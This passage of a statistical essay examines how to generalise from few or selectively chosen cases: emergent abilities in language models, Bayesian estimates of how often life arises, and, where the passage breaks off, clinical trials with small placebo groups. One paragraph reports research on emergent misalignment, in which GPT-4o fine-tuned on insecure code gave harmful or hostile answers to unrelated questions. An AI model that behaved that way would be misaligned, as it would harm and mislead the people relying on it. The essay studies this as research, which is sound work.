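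Moving from 10% to 30% changes the odds from 1:9 to 3:7, which takes a likelihood ratio of nearly 4. What Sempere knew about AI would have to be almost four times as probable if AI is going to jump as if it isn't. That isn't an outrageous claim, but he gave no argument for a ratio of 4 rather than 2 or 8. Starting from 10%, a ratio of 2 would have given 18% and a ratio of 8 would have given 47%.

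The starting point also matters. A ratio of nearly 4 raises his lower figure from 8% to about 25% and his upper figure from 24% to about 55%. Two people could agree about all 50 technologies and about everything they know of AI, and still disagree about whether a jump is more likely than not, because one counts only clear breaks in good data and the other counts any big break.

Sempere proposed repeating the exercise with Wikipedia's timelines of computing, which would give a prior from a field much closer to AI. This would require deciding whether to record AlexNet as three to six years' worth of progress in a young contest or as the event after which a field changed its methods.

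## Emergent abilities of language models since 2022

In June 2022, five months after Steinhardt's post, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) adapted his definition of emergence and collected dozens of examples from language models. Jason Wei later published a list of 137. The longer lists did not fix the main weakness of Steinhardt's argument, and researchers began to dispute whether most of the new entries were examples of emergence at all.

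### From four examples to 137

Wei and colleagues narrowed the definition to apply it to test results. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They looked for tests on which small models do no better than guessing and models above a certain size do much better. On a set of arithmetic problems, for example, the GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did until they reached 68 billion.

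Another example was a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance, and its developers suspected that its design was the cause. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design, later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters.

The narrower definition covers only abilities that a small model lacks and a larger one has, so it leaves out some of what Steinhardt had in mind. The rise of learning from data, for example, was a change in how people build AI. But the definition allowed Wei and colleagues to count emergent abilities as a share of all the tasks they examined. Two of them sorted by hand all 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of tests contributed by many researchers.

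| How scores changed as models grew | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Near guessing, then well above it (emergent) | 67 | 32% |
| Steady improvement | 58 | 28% |
| No model beat guessing | 45 | 21% |
| Other patterns, or too little data | 40 | 19% |

This is a much better basis for estimating how often emergence occurs than a list of successes. Arithmetic and mathematics had a relatively low share of emergent tasks, contrary to the impression given by the famous early examples, some of which involved arithmetic. The 32% still isn't a rate for tasks in general, because BIG-Bench's organisers wanted tasks they believed were beyond the models of the time. Small models were therefore likely to fail them, as the definition of emergence requires.

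*137 emergent abilities of large language models*, a list by Wei, draws most of its entries from two benchmarks. It includes 67 tasks from BIG-Bench and 51 subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects from law to physics. Of the 51 MMLU subjects, 44 first appear with the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. The next smaller version had 7 billion parameters, so nobody could see whether scores jumped or rose steadily between the two sizes. The original paper had listed MMLU three times, once for each of three model families. The number of entries from this exam therefore depends on whether it is counted as a whole, by model family or by subject.

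### How steady progress can look like a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came mainly from how researchers scored the tests. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that bigger models perform better, but that there was no evidence of a whole greater than the sum of its parts.

A language model produces text in *tokens*, which are short pieces such as a word or a few digits. During training, it learns to give the correct next token a higher probability. The *loss* measures how badly it does: it is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over many tokens. Loss usually falls smoothly as models grow. Schaeffer and colleagues illustrated this with a power law, in which a model with N parameters gets a single token right with probability

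$$p(N) = \exp\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right)$$

where c is positive and α is negative, so that p rises towards 1 as N grows. If an answer has L tokens and a test gives credit only when all of them are right, the chance of a correct answer is about p(N) multiplied by itself L times, or p(N)^L. The table shows what this does to an answer of ten tokens.

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of a fully correct answer |
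|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.006 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |

The number of wrong tokens falls by one at each step, but the share of fully correct answers hardly moves at first, then rises more in the last step than in all the earlier ones together. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model in the top row has about a 91% chance of getting nothing right on a test of 100 questions, so it would appear to lack the ability. On 10,000 questions, it would get about ten right. The calculation treats errors on different tokens as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admitted is false, but the curves look much like the published ones.

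"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) tested whether jumps in ability come from the choice of metric, using GPT-3 models on multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. As the models grew, accuracy jumped on the longer answers, but the same answers improved smoothly when scored by how many tokens would have to change to make them correct. A larger test set showed that even the smallest model did better than chance. The paper also rescored tasks on which LaMDA had jumped, using the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities, and those jumps disappeared too. It then deliberately produced jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by scoring them with a harsh metric.

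Schaeffer and colleagues' survey of BIG-Bench found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under one of two scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice, both of which can make steady progress look like a jump. This is weaker evidence that scoring causes the jumps than it seems, because the figure doesn't account for how often the two methods were used. If 90% of all the results came from them, one would expect about 90% of the jumps to come from them even if the scoring had no effect. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answered this by noting that BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, and that the jumps didn't appear under the other methods.

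Wei and colleagues had anticipated that the choice of scoring method could make gradual progress look like a jump. On six tasks where LaMDA's scores jumped, they found that its loss had been improving even while its scores were no better than guessing. They also found three tasks where the jump remained under every available scoring method, including some that give partial credit. That isn't decisive, because Schaeffer and colleagues say that one partial-credit method, which compares sequences of words, can also distort progress.

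Smooth progress beneath a jump in scores weakens only part of Steinhardt's argument. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so someone who needs correct sums gains something new when the share of correct answers rises from 0.1% to 35%. Steinhardt also allowed emergence to be gradual, as with the specialisation of labour. But smooth progress does count against calling the change a phase transition, and forecasters can extrapolate from it if they look beyond the final scores.

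### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists didn't think the Stanford work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence, and the 2026 overview *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the suddenness as contested. Several later studies looked for jumps that don't depend on a strict scoring method.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same data and compared their test scores with their loss instead of their size. They tested the three main models, which had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, repeatedly during training. On eight of twelve tests, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four, all three models scored close to chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. Models of different sizes with the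 same loss got nearly the same scores, so a smaller model could acquire an ability if it trained for long enough to reach the threshold.

The four tests formed two pairs, MMLU with a similar Chinese exam and a set of school maths problems with its Chinese translation. Du and colleagues applied finer measures only to the exams. There, the average probability that a model gave to the correct answer showed the same threshold as accuracy did. Scores climbed gradually once the models had passed the threshold, so "jump" is a strong word for the change.

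The Brier score, by contrast, began to improve before the threshold. Du and colleagues argued that this early improvement need not mean that the models were getting better at the exam, and a small calculation supports them. Suppose a model guesses at random on four-option questions and assigns all its probability to its guess. It is right a quarter of the time, and its average Brier score, where lower is better, is 1.5. If it learns only to spread the probability evenly over the four options, its score falls to 0.75, even though the average probability it assigns to the correct answer is still 25%.

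So a fine-grained measure can also mislead by showing steady progress before a model has learned anything about the subject. This matters for the Stanford argument because the LaMDA jumps disappeared under the Brier score. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that larger models gave less extreme probabilities on three LaMDA tasks. Some of the smooth improvement may have come from this change rather than from learning about the subject.

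Other evidence comes from tasks that small networks can't do at all. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a puzzle in which a network has to look up a series of linked facts, and argues that a network with too few layers cannot solve it at a given difficulty, whatever the scoring method. That supports the existence claim but is little help in estimating how many of the 137 entries have a similar explanation.

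Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, reported a transition during the training of one small model on the works of Shakespeare. The number of correct words and other features of its vocabulary shifted abruptly, although its loss showed nothing unusual. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a single small model and from measures designed to reveal transitions. If changing the metric can make a jump disappear, researchers can also find one by trying enough metrics.

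### The same network with a different random start

Most published curves show one model of each size, because large models are expensive to train. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models. In one experiment, they trained 200 networks of each size to add numbers up to 35 digits long and tested them on 40-digit numbers. Networks of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting values of the parameters and the order of the training data.

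At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, those that did well and those that failed. The share that did well rose gradually with size, but a researcher who trained only one network of each size could see performance either rise steadily or jump suddenly, depending on the random seeds.

Suppose that a network's chance of learning a task is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing sizes. A laboratory that trains one network of each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump from failure to success. Another laboratory could see such a jump at a different size. Both would correctly report an abrupt change in their own networks, but they would be wrong to treat the size at which it happened as a threshold for all networks.

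Zhao and colleagues still found two groups of networks when they replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer, so they didn't conclude that the jumps were a mirage. No network with fewer than three layers succeeded, and the group of successful networks appeared abruptly at three layers. This threshold was real, but it was smaller than the size at which most networks learned the task.

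The training data mattered as much as the seed. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues took a language model with half a billion parameters, randomised its final layers and retrained 80 copies on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When the questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored nearly zero because they hadn't learned to answer in the required format. At 10%, some still scored nearly zero and the rest scored 25% or more, which is at least as good as guessing. Above 20%, all of them reached about that level. A model three times as large reached it consistently at 10%, so more relevant data had the same effect as a larger model. The two groups at 10% were also visible in the loss (p < 0.001).

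According to Zhao and colleagues, MMLU scores jump when a model learns how to answer multiple-choice questions. If so, the jumps in the 51 MMLU subjects on Wei's list may all reflect this one change.

The claim that 8% of the BIG-Bench jumps remain emergent is attributed to Schaeffer and colleagues, but they found that just under 8% of the jumps appeared under scoring methods other than exact match and multiple choice. That finding doesn't show that anyone rescored those cases and still found a jump. Nobody can yet say reliably how many of the 137 jumps remain emergent.

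### GPT-3 as zero cases, one case or seventeen

Few-shot learning was Steinhardt's 2020 episode, and the GPT-3 part of it alone can produce very different counts.

GPT-3 could count as zero, one or 17 cases of emergence, depending on what is counted. Judged by its loss, it is zero cases, because loss fell smoothly as the models grew, close to what researchers could have predicted from smaller ones. Judged by what people could do with it, it is one case, because they could give it a new task without retraining it. The count of 17 comes from the BIG-Bench tasks that Wei's list attributes to GPT-3. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes an objection to this higher count, that learning from examples in the prompt might explain many of the supposedly separate abilities.

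GPT-3 beat the best specialised systems on two question-answering tests, but its scores on both had improved smoothly with size. Wei and colleagues wrote that such abilities were "not necessarily emergent", but that they contributed to a sociological change in the field, as researchers moved from building a model for each task to using one general model for many. Steinhardt counted a change in how a whole field works as emergence, and his examples included the move to deep networks.

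These people could all agree on every measurement. For the same reason, readers could dispute Sempere's remark that GPT-3 was perhaps a discontinuity without either side being wrong about the facts.

### A rule for counting what came after

Steinhardt expected more emergence, and more frequent emergence. To test that on later events, we need to decide what counts before looking at them. Zhilin Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, considers a claim of emergence stronger if it survives a change of metric, of the data examined and of the prompt, and if there is a mechanism behind it. A workable rule for phase transitions in this spirit has four conditions:

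- The change is widely known, concerns language models in general use and first appeared after Steinhardt's post.
- It comes from more parameters, data or computing power, while the method stays the same.
- It is sharp on a measure that gives partial credit, and it appears in more than one training run.
- Changes that arrive together from the same cause count once.

The first condition excludes laboratory puzzles like the addition task, because researchers can invent as many of those as they like.

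**Step-by-step reasoning in prompts.** Later in January 2022, researchers at Google showed that language models solve more maths problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps. There is a good case for including this example because the technique beat ordinary prompting only in models with around 100 billion parameters. But the tests gave credit only for correct final answers. Wei and colleagues replied that this scoring doesn't explain why the intermediate steps suddenly improve. That is a fair point, but nobody in these studies measured that improvement with a partial-credit score across several runs.

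**ChatGPT.** *Emergence* (2025) compares the effect of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to a phase transition in the field, because language models suddenly seemed able to do things that some people had thought a decade away. This candidate fails the second condition because much of the improvement came from training on human feedback. In an earlier OpenAI experiment, such training let a model with 1.3 billion parameters beat much larger models in human ratings.

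In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained through reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to maths and programming problems without providing worked solutions. During training, the model's score on a difficult maths competition rose from about 16% to 71%. Its reasoning became longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a shift in such models from following procedures to planning strategically. This looks like a qualitative change, and it grew with the amount of training, but reinforcement learning was a new stage in the method. The score also climbed over thousands of training steps instead of jumping, which makes this a good candidate for gradual emergence rather than a phase transition.

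**Emergent misalignment.** In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. A small, narrow change in training had altered its behaviour broadly. Training on secure code did not have this effect, so the content of the data mattered, not just the quantity. Later in 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues produced the same behaviour in a model with only half a billion parameters. "Emergent" here means that the developers didn't deliberately build in the behaviour, which is close to the definition by Bommasani and colleagues that Steinhardt had rejected.

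| Candidate | More scale with the same method? | Sharp with partial credit, in several runs? | Counts as a phase transition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompts (2022) | Yes | Not shown | No |
| ChatGPT (2022) | No | Not shown | No |
| Reasoning from reinforcement learning (2025) | Partly | No, gradual | No |
| Emergent misalignment (2025) | No | Not shown | No |

Under this rule, none of the four cases counts, though all four would count for someone who accepts any surprising and widely noticed change in behaviour. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, PaLM alone, which Google announced in April 2022, added 42 BIG-Bench tasks to the count.

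These differences are too large for the count to show a trend. The power-law curve fitted to Steinhardt's dates predicted about 2.2 more episodes in the five years from January 2022, and a constant rate predicted about 0.3. With only a few months of those five years left, a count of zero favours the constant rate by about 7 to 1, while a count of four favours the accelerating curve by more than 500 to 1.

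Neither ratio should persuade anyone, because Steinhardt chose the original four examples by a different rule. The strict rule would leave at most few-shot learning, because grokking happened in small networks on artificial puzzles and the two shifts in method took years. The loose rule would include all four, but it would surely also include other surprises from before 2022 that Steinhardt left out.

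Still, events after 2022 favour the vaguer part of his forecast. Language models began to behave in ways that most people familiar with 2021 systems would have called qualitatively new, partly because of greater scale. The evidence for sharp transitions in widely used models is much weaker, and there is no usable evidence that such transitions have become more frequent.

### One break in an overall trend

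Researchers can avoid arguing about individual abilities by combining many tests into one score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, does this with its Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it found that the best score grew about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier pace of about 8 points a year. Extending the earlier trend from April 2024 would have underestimated the best score at the end of 2025 by roughly 12 points. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch later estimated the pace since September 2024 at about 14 points a year.

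This is the kind of break in a trend that Steinhardt warned engineers about. But a single break, followed by about two years of fairly steady growth, can't show that breaks are becoming more common. It was also a change in the rate of growth rather than a sudden jump. The faster growth roughly coincides with the arrival of models trained to reason, which suggests that a new method, and not only more scale, caused part of it.

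An index like this can't show whether single abilities appear suddenly. If a hundred abilities each appeared suddenly, but on different dates spread over several years, the average would still rise smoothly. A model's loss can likewise fall smoothly while single abilities jump, because it averages over an enormous variety of text.

### A list drawn up in advance

Wei's list and the 2025 survey have the same selection effect as Steinhardt's list. Wei's list grew because he looked for emergent abilities and invited readers to send him any he had missed. The 2025 survey selected papers by searching for the phrase "Emergent Abilities", so it would have missed a study that found only steady improvement and never used the phrase.

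Wei and colleagues also listed the 45 BIG-Bench tasks on which no model did better than guessing, and suggested that these were candidates for future emergence. This list is more useful but has received much less attention. Like Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations, it has a fixed denominator, and nobody could have chosen its entries by outcome because the outcomes were not yet known.

One of the 45 is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles that require the solver to infer a rule from a few coloured grids. François Chollet, who devised the puzzles, reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5% on them in 2024 and that the company's o3 scored 76% that December. This is better evidence than another entry on a list of past jumps, but it is still limited because a solver gets credit only if every square in the grid is right, o3 used the new reasoning methods, and OpenAI had trained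 it on some of the public puzzles.

The definition also makes it too easy for predictions of emergence to come true. All the small models of 2022 failed these 45 tasks, so any task that a larger model later succeeds at counts as "absent in smaller models and present in larger ones", even if progress was perfectly smooth. Predicting that some of the 45 will emerge therefore amounts to predicting that language models will learn to do things they couldn't do before.

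A stricter version would use a partial-credit measure chosen in advance for each task, test models at closely spaced sizes with several random seeds, and state how steep a rise has to be to count. If ten of the 45 tasks then passed, and the tasks were independent, a flat prior would give a 95% interval of about 12% to 36% for the rate of sharp emergence among tasks of this kind. That range is wide, but adding another hundred examples to the list of 137 would not give any estimate of the rate.

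## The origin of life, a single example

Astrobiologists have only one inhabited planet to reason from. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) reports that Earth had oceans about 4.4 billion years ago and that rocks in Greenland preserve microbial structures about 3.7 billion years old. Many people infer that life arises readily on planets like the young Earth, because otherwise such an early start would have been unlikely.

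Earth proves that life can arise. How often it arises is much harder to establish, because observers would find that life had arisen on their own planet whether it was common or rare. The evidence is therefore selected even though nobody chose it, as an author might choose examples. One planet would still be enough if we knew that all similar planets behave alike, as samples of an element do, but we don't know whether they do.

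### Why observers should expect an early start

Suppose a million planets each stay habitable for five billion years, and life has a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting on each planet in any billion years. Life will start on about 5,000 planets, roughly 1,000 in each billion years. Only a tenth of those 5,000 will have life within the first 500 million years.

Now suppose evolution needs four billion years to turn microbes into creatures that can date rocks. Such creatures can appear only on the 1,000 or so planets where life started in the first billion years. On half of those planets, life started in the first 500 million years. So half of these creatures would find that life on their planet started very early, even though 99.5% of habitable planets never had any life.

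If life started easily, say ten times per billion years on average, about 99% of observers would find a start that early. The likelihood ratio between easy and rare life is therefore only about 2. It depends on how long evolution takes:

| Time evolution needs (billion years) | Observers who find a start in the first 500 million years, if life is rare | Likelihood ratio for easy life |
|---|---|---|
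| 0 | 10% | 10 |
| 2 | 17% | 6 |
| 4 | 50% | 2 |
| 4.5 | 100% | 1 |

In the bottom row, the early start carries no information. Nobody knows which row applies to Earth, because we have seen intelligence evolve only once.

### Spiegel and Turner's model

Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, turned this reasoning into a formula. They assumed that once a planet becomes habitable, life arises at a constant but unknown rate, λ, per billion years. The chance that it has started after a time t is then 1 − e^(−λt). They wrote the probability of Earth's early start, given that observers exist now, as

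$$P(\text{early start} \mid \lambda) = \frac{1-e^{-\lambda\,\Delta t_1}}{1-e^{-\lambda\,\Delta t_2}}$$

Δt₁ is the time from the first habitable conditions to the earliest evidence of life, and Δt₂ is the time from those conditions to the latest that life could have started and still left time for us to evolve. The numerator is the chance that life starts as early as it did on Earth. Dividing by the denominator restricts the comparison to planets that could have observers by now.

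The formula gives 1 when λ is very large and Δt₁/Δt₂, which does not depend on λ, when λ is very small. If life hardly ever starts, it is equally likely to start at any point in the available time on the few planets where it does. Life's early start on Earth is therefore just as probable if life arises on one planet in a thousand as if it arises on one in a trillion, and a more precise date would not help us choose between those two possibilities.

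Life's early start can favour a very high rate of origin over a very low one by a factor of at most Δt₂/Δt₁, where Δt₁ is the time within which life appeared and Δt₂ is the longest it could have taken. In Spiegel and Turner's optimistic case, life appeared within 200 million years and could have taken up to 3 billion, so the factor is 15. In their conservative cases, it appeared within 800 million years and could have taken only up to 900 million, so the factor is about 1.1. They also tried a hypothetical start within 10 million years, which gives a factor of 300, but stressed that no direct evidence supports such an early date.

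### Three priors and three answers

To get a probability for λ itself, Spiegel and Turner needed a prior, and they compared three. One was uniform in λ, up to 1,000 per billion years. Another was uniform in the logarithm of λ, so that every tenfold range got the same weight. The last was uniform in 1/λ, the average wait for life. For the illustration here, the lowest rate allowed under the last two is 0.001 per billion years. Putting the optimistic case into the formula gives these chances that life is slow, meaning that the average wait exceeds a billion years:

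| Prior | Chance that life is slow, before the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform in λ | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Uniform in log λ | 50% | 9% |
| Uniform in 1/λ | 99.9% | 99.4% |

(Spiegel and Turner themselves reported about 12% for the middle row, somewhat more than their published inputs seem to give.)

The priors in the top and bottom rows start at odds of about 1,000 to 1 in opposite directions, so a factor of 15 can't overturn either. Each strongly favors one answer, even though both look neutral. Rates between 0 and 1 make up only a thousandth of the range from 0 to 1,000, so spreading belief evenly over λ means being nearly certain that life arises quickly. Spreading it evenly over waits of up to a trillion years means being nearly certain that life arises slowly.

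This had already misled people. *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (Brewer, 2008) described an earlier analysis by Lineweaver and Davis, which put the chance of life arising in the first billion years on an Earth-like planet at more than 13%, with 95% confidence. Spiegel and Turner showed that the analysis had in effect started from a flat prior for this chance. Such a prior assigns only a one-in-a-million probability to the chance being below one in a million, so it effectively ruled out extremely rare life before any evidence was considered.

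Spiegel and Turner preferred the logarithmic prior, because it expresses ignorance of even the order of magnitude. It still requires a lowest possible rate, and nobody knows what that should be. They tried three, corresponding roughly to life arising once per 200 stars, once in our galaxy and once in the observable universe, if each star has one Earth-like planet. With the same optimistic dates, the formula gives:

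| Lowest rate allowed (per billion years) | Chance that life is slow, before | After | Median rate after | Rate exceeded with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 50% | 9% | 44 | 0.1 |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 79% | 24% | 24 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻²² | 88% | 38% | 10 | 10⁻¹⁹ |

The median falls only about fourfold, while the lower bound falls by 18 orders of magnitude. Reporting only the best estimate would make the result look stable and hide nearly all of the uncertainty. Spiegel and Turner concluded that life's early start should encourage enthusiasts for extraterrestrial life but doesn't justify high confidence.

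### Is our existence evidence too?

So far only the date of life's origin, and not the fact that life originated on Earth, has counted as evidence. The physicist Brandon Carter defended this approach in 1983. Observers will always find that life arose on their own planet, whether it arises easily or hardly ever, so this finding is not evidence for either possibility.

*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (Baak and Snoek, 2026) sides with Daniel Whitmire, a critic of Carter. When a coin has landed heads many times in a row, we ask how probable the run was before the tosses, rather than treating it as certain because we have already seen it. Whitmire thinks we should ask the same about life on Earth. The analogy is incomplete, though, because someone would have seen the coin land tails, while nobody would have been here to notice that life had failed to start.

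Baak and Snoek calculate the probability that at least one technological civilisation would exist in the observable universe. If a theory predicts an average of n such civilisations, that probability is 1 − e^(−n), which is below 5% when n is below 0.051. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, keep Carter's selection effect and still get almost the same expression for the chance that any observers exist. On either approach, our existence counts against theories on which the universe would probably be empty, and hardly against any others. If there are 10²² habitable planets, Baak and Snoek's limit excludes only theories that put the chance of a civilisation arising on each planet below about 5 in 10²⁴.

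A rival rule, proposed by the statistician Radford Neal, gives a much more hopeful answer. Under it, each of us asks how probable it is that someone with exactly our memories exists somewhere. More inhabited planets mean more chances for such a person, so the rule favours abundant life. Brewer and colleagues calculate that, starting from a logarithmic prior, someone who had spent her whole life in a cell could use the rule to become 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand. They regard that as a reason to reject the rule. It does seem too much to learn without observing anything outside the cell, but philosophers have not agreed on a replacement.

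### Kipping's fast and slow origins

Spiegel and Turner had to guess how long evolution needs. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, treated that as a second unknown rate. He also narrowed the question from estimating the rate at which life arises to comparing two extremes, one where life starts almost at once and one where it would usually fail to start at all.

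Let T be the time for which Earth can support complex life, about 5.3 billion years, and let t′ be the time from the first oceans to the earliest evidence of life. Suppose that life and intelligence are both slow. Then every pair of waiting times that fits within T is equally likely. Plotted on a graph, these pairs fill a triangle of area T²/2. The pairs that match Earth's record, with life before t′ and intelligence about now, fill a square of area t′², so the record has a probability of 2t′²/T². If life is fast and only intelligence is slow, a single wait has to end within a period of length t′, which has a probability of t′/T. The likelihood ratio is therefore

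$$\frac{P(\text{record} \mid \text{fast life})}{P(\text{record} \mid \text{slow life})} = \frac{t'/T}{2t'^2/T^2} = \frac{T}{2t'}$$

A slightly different formula applies when t′ is large. Kipping's results for four pieces of evidence were:

| Earliest evidence of life | Age (billion years) | t′ (billion years) | Ratio in favour of fast life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microfossils in Australia | 3.465 | 0.939 | 2.8 |
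| Microbial structures in Greenland | 3.7 | 0.7 | 3.8 |
| Carbon in ancient zircon crystals (disputed) | 4.1 | 0.304 | 8.7 |
| Estimated age of the last universal common ancestor | 4.2 | 0.204 | 13 |

These are minimum values in Kipping's model, because the ratio rises if intelligence evolves faster. The method would have favoured a slow origin of life if the earliest evidence had been less than about 680 million years old. He found only a weak preference, about 3 to 2, for the view that intelligence would rarely evolve again if Earth's history were rerun.

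Brewer and colleagues showed that Kipping's approach doesn't contradict Brewer's 2008 calculation, although the formulas differ. Brewer took the present date as given and used only the date of life's origin. Kipping also used the fact that intelligence appeared late in Earth's habitable period.

The 2025 result was the first to pass 10 to 1, a conventional threshold for "strong evidence". When Kipping changed the other inputs, the ratio stayed above 11 for any future lifespan of the biosphere, and at about 10 even if an unknown civilisation had arisen 535 million years ago. If life began on Mars and later reached Earth, the ratio could fall to 9.

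But Kipping kept the assumption that intelligence depends on a single random event. Carter thought there might be several *hard steps*, which *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) describes as essential to the outcome and improbable in the time available. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), Carter considered whether the origin of life was one of them. If k slow steps have to follow it, the same reasoning changes the ratio to T/((k+1)t′), because more later steps leave less time for the first. With five later steps, the 13 becomes about 4. Kipping's minimum therefore holds for any speed of evolution, but only under the single-event assumption.

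### How old is the last universal common ancestor?

The ratio of 13 also depends on the age of the last universal common ancestor (LUCA), the most recent ancestor shared by all known cellular life. No fossil provides this date. Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues (2024), in *The nature of the last universal common ancestor*, estimated it from differences between the genes of living species. They used five sets of genes that had duplicated before LUCA. Each later split between species therefore appears twice in the family tree, and a known date for a split can constrain it twice. They had 13 such dates and assumed that LUCA could not be older than the Moon-forming impact, about 4.51 billion years ago.

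Their estimate was 4.2 billion years, with a 95% interval of 4.09 to 4.33 and a wider composite range of 3.94 to 4.52. Kipping's tests assumed an age of 4.2 billion years. His formula gives a ratio of 8.4 at 4.09 and 5.7 at 3.94, so the result passes the threshold only if the 4.2 estimate is nearly right.

There are reasons to doubt the date. *A New View of the Last Universal Common Ancestor* (Goldman and Becerra, 2024) points out that it leaves only 100 to 200 million years between the origin of life and LUCA, which Moody and colleagues believe was about as complex as some modern microbes. Quanta Magazine reported that some experts think this is too little time, and that Moody expects parts of the work to be proved wrong. The methods can also give dates that are far too old. *Reduced Amino Acid Substitution Matrices Find Traces of Ancient Coding Alphabets* describes standard calculations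 on an ancient family of proteins that, without an upper limit on age, would place the start of life at least three billion years before the Earth existed. Two of Moody and colleagues' five gene sets belong to that family. This makes their interval look too narrow, but it doesn't show that 4.2 billion years is wrong, since they did impose a limit and their other genes gave compatible dates.

How much someone doubts the date depends partly on how quickly they think life starts, which is the question the date is supposed to settle. Someone who thinks life starts slowly has good reason to suspect an estimate that leaves so little time. Two people can therefore read the same genetic study and reasonably give its date different weights.

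Even if the date is right, Kipping's result applies only to planets with conditions like the early Earth's, and he cautions that these may be incredibly rare. It also compares only the two ends of the scale, so it can't distinguish rare life from extremely rare life.

### Reporting a result from one case

Kipping's ratio doesn't depend on a prior, but the probability that life is fast does. He treated the two extremes as equally probable at the start. The table shows what the ratios do to other starting points:

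| Ratio in favour of fast life | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 1% | Starting point that leads to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | 79% | 30% | 4% | 21% |
| 8.7 | 90% | 49% | 8% | 10% |
| 13 | 93% | 59% | 12% | 7% |

The last column shows the prior probability at which the conclusion flips. For a likelihood ratio K it is 1/(1+K), so anyone can calculate it without choosing a prior. With a ratio of 13, readers should think fast life more likely than not if they gave it more than about a 7% chance beforehand. They can then debate whether the prior should be above or below 7%, which is easier than arguing about an unstated prior. If Steinhardt's four episodes gave a ratio of 3, frequent emergence would be more likely than not only for readers who had already given it more than a 25% chance.

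A single flip point isn't enough for a quantity such as λ, which could lie anywhere over many orders of magnitude. A fair report would give results under several priors and vary the limits of each. With Spiegel and Turner's optimistic dates and a logarithmic prior, a slow origin of life becomes more likely than a fast one only if the prior's lower limit is below about 10⁻³⁶ per billion years. This makes a fast origin look like a fairly safe conclusion for people who accept that kind of prior, but it doesn't raise the lower bound on the rate.

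A prior called objective still needs these checks. Kipping recommended the Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution as an objective prior for the share of reruns of Earth's history in which life would start. It favours shares near zero and near one equally, but it gives only a 2% chance to shares below one in a thousand and about 0.06% to shares below one in a million. Someone who thinks the origin of life might need an extremely unlikely chemical accident would not accept this prior as neutral.

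Finding a second, independent origin of life would change the problem far more than a better date for the first. Our existence guarantees that we find life on Earth, but not on Mars. Spiegel and Turner considered the case in which life had also arisen on Mars during a habitable period of 500 million years, at the same rate as on Earth and without travelling between the planets. The probability of that second origin approaches zero as λ does, so very low rates would no longer fit the evidence. With their optimistic dates for Earth and a logarithmic prior, the chance that life arises slowly would fall to about 1%, whether the lowest rate the prior allowed was 10⁻³ or 10⁻²².

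## Clinical trials that borrow from earlier trials

Statisticians who plan clinical trials can calculate how much more they would learn from a new case than from better data on an old one. They often have only a few patients in their own trial and results from similar but not identical earlier trials. They have worked out rules for combining the two.

### Six patients on placebo

*Anti-interleukin-17A monoclonal antibody secukinumab in treatment of ankylosing spondylitis* (Baeten, Baraliakos and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial of a new Novartis drug in 30 people with a chronic inflammation of the spine. The researchers gave 24 patients the drug and six a placebo, then counted how many in each group met a standard criterion for a 20% improvement after six weeks. Some patients improve on placebo too, so the researchers needed to know how many would have improved without the drug, but six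 people were too few to estimate this reliably.

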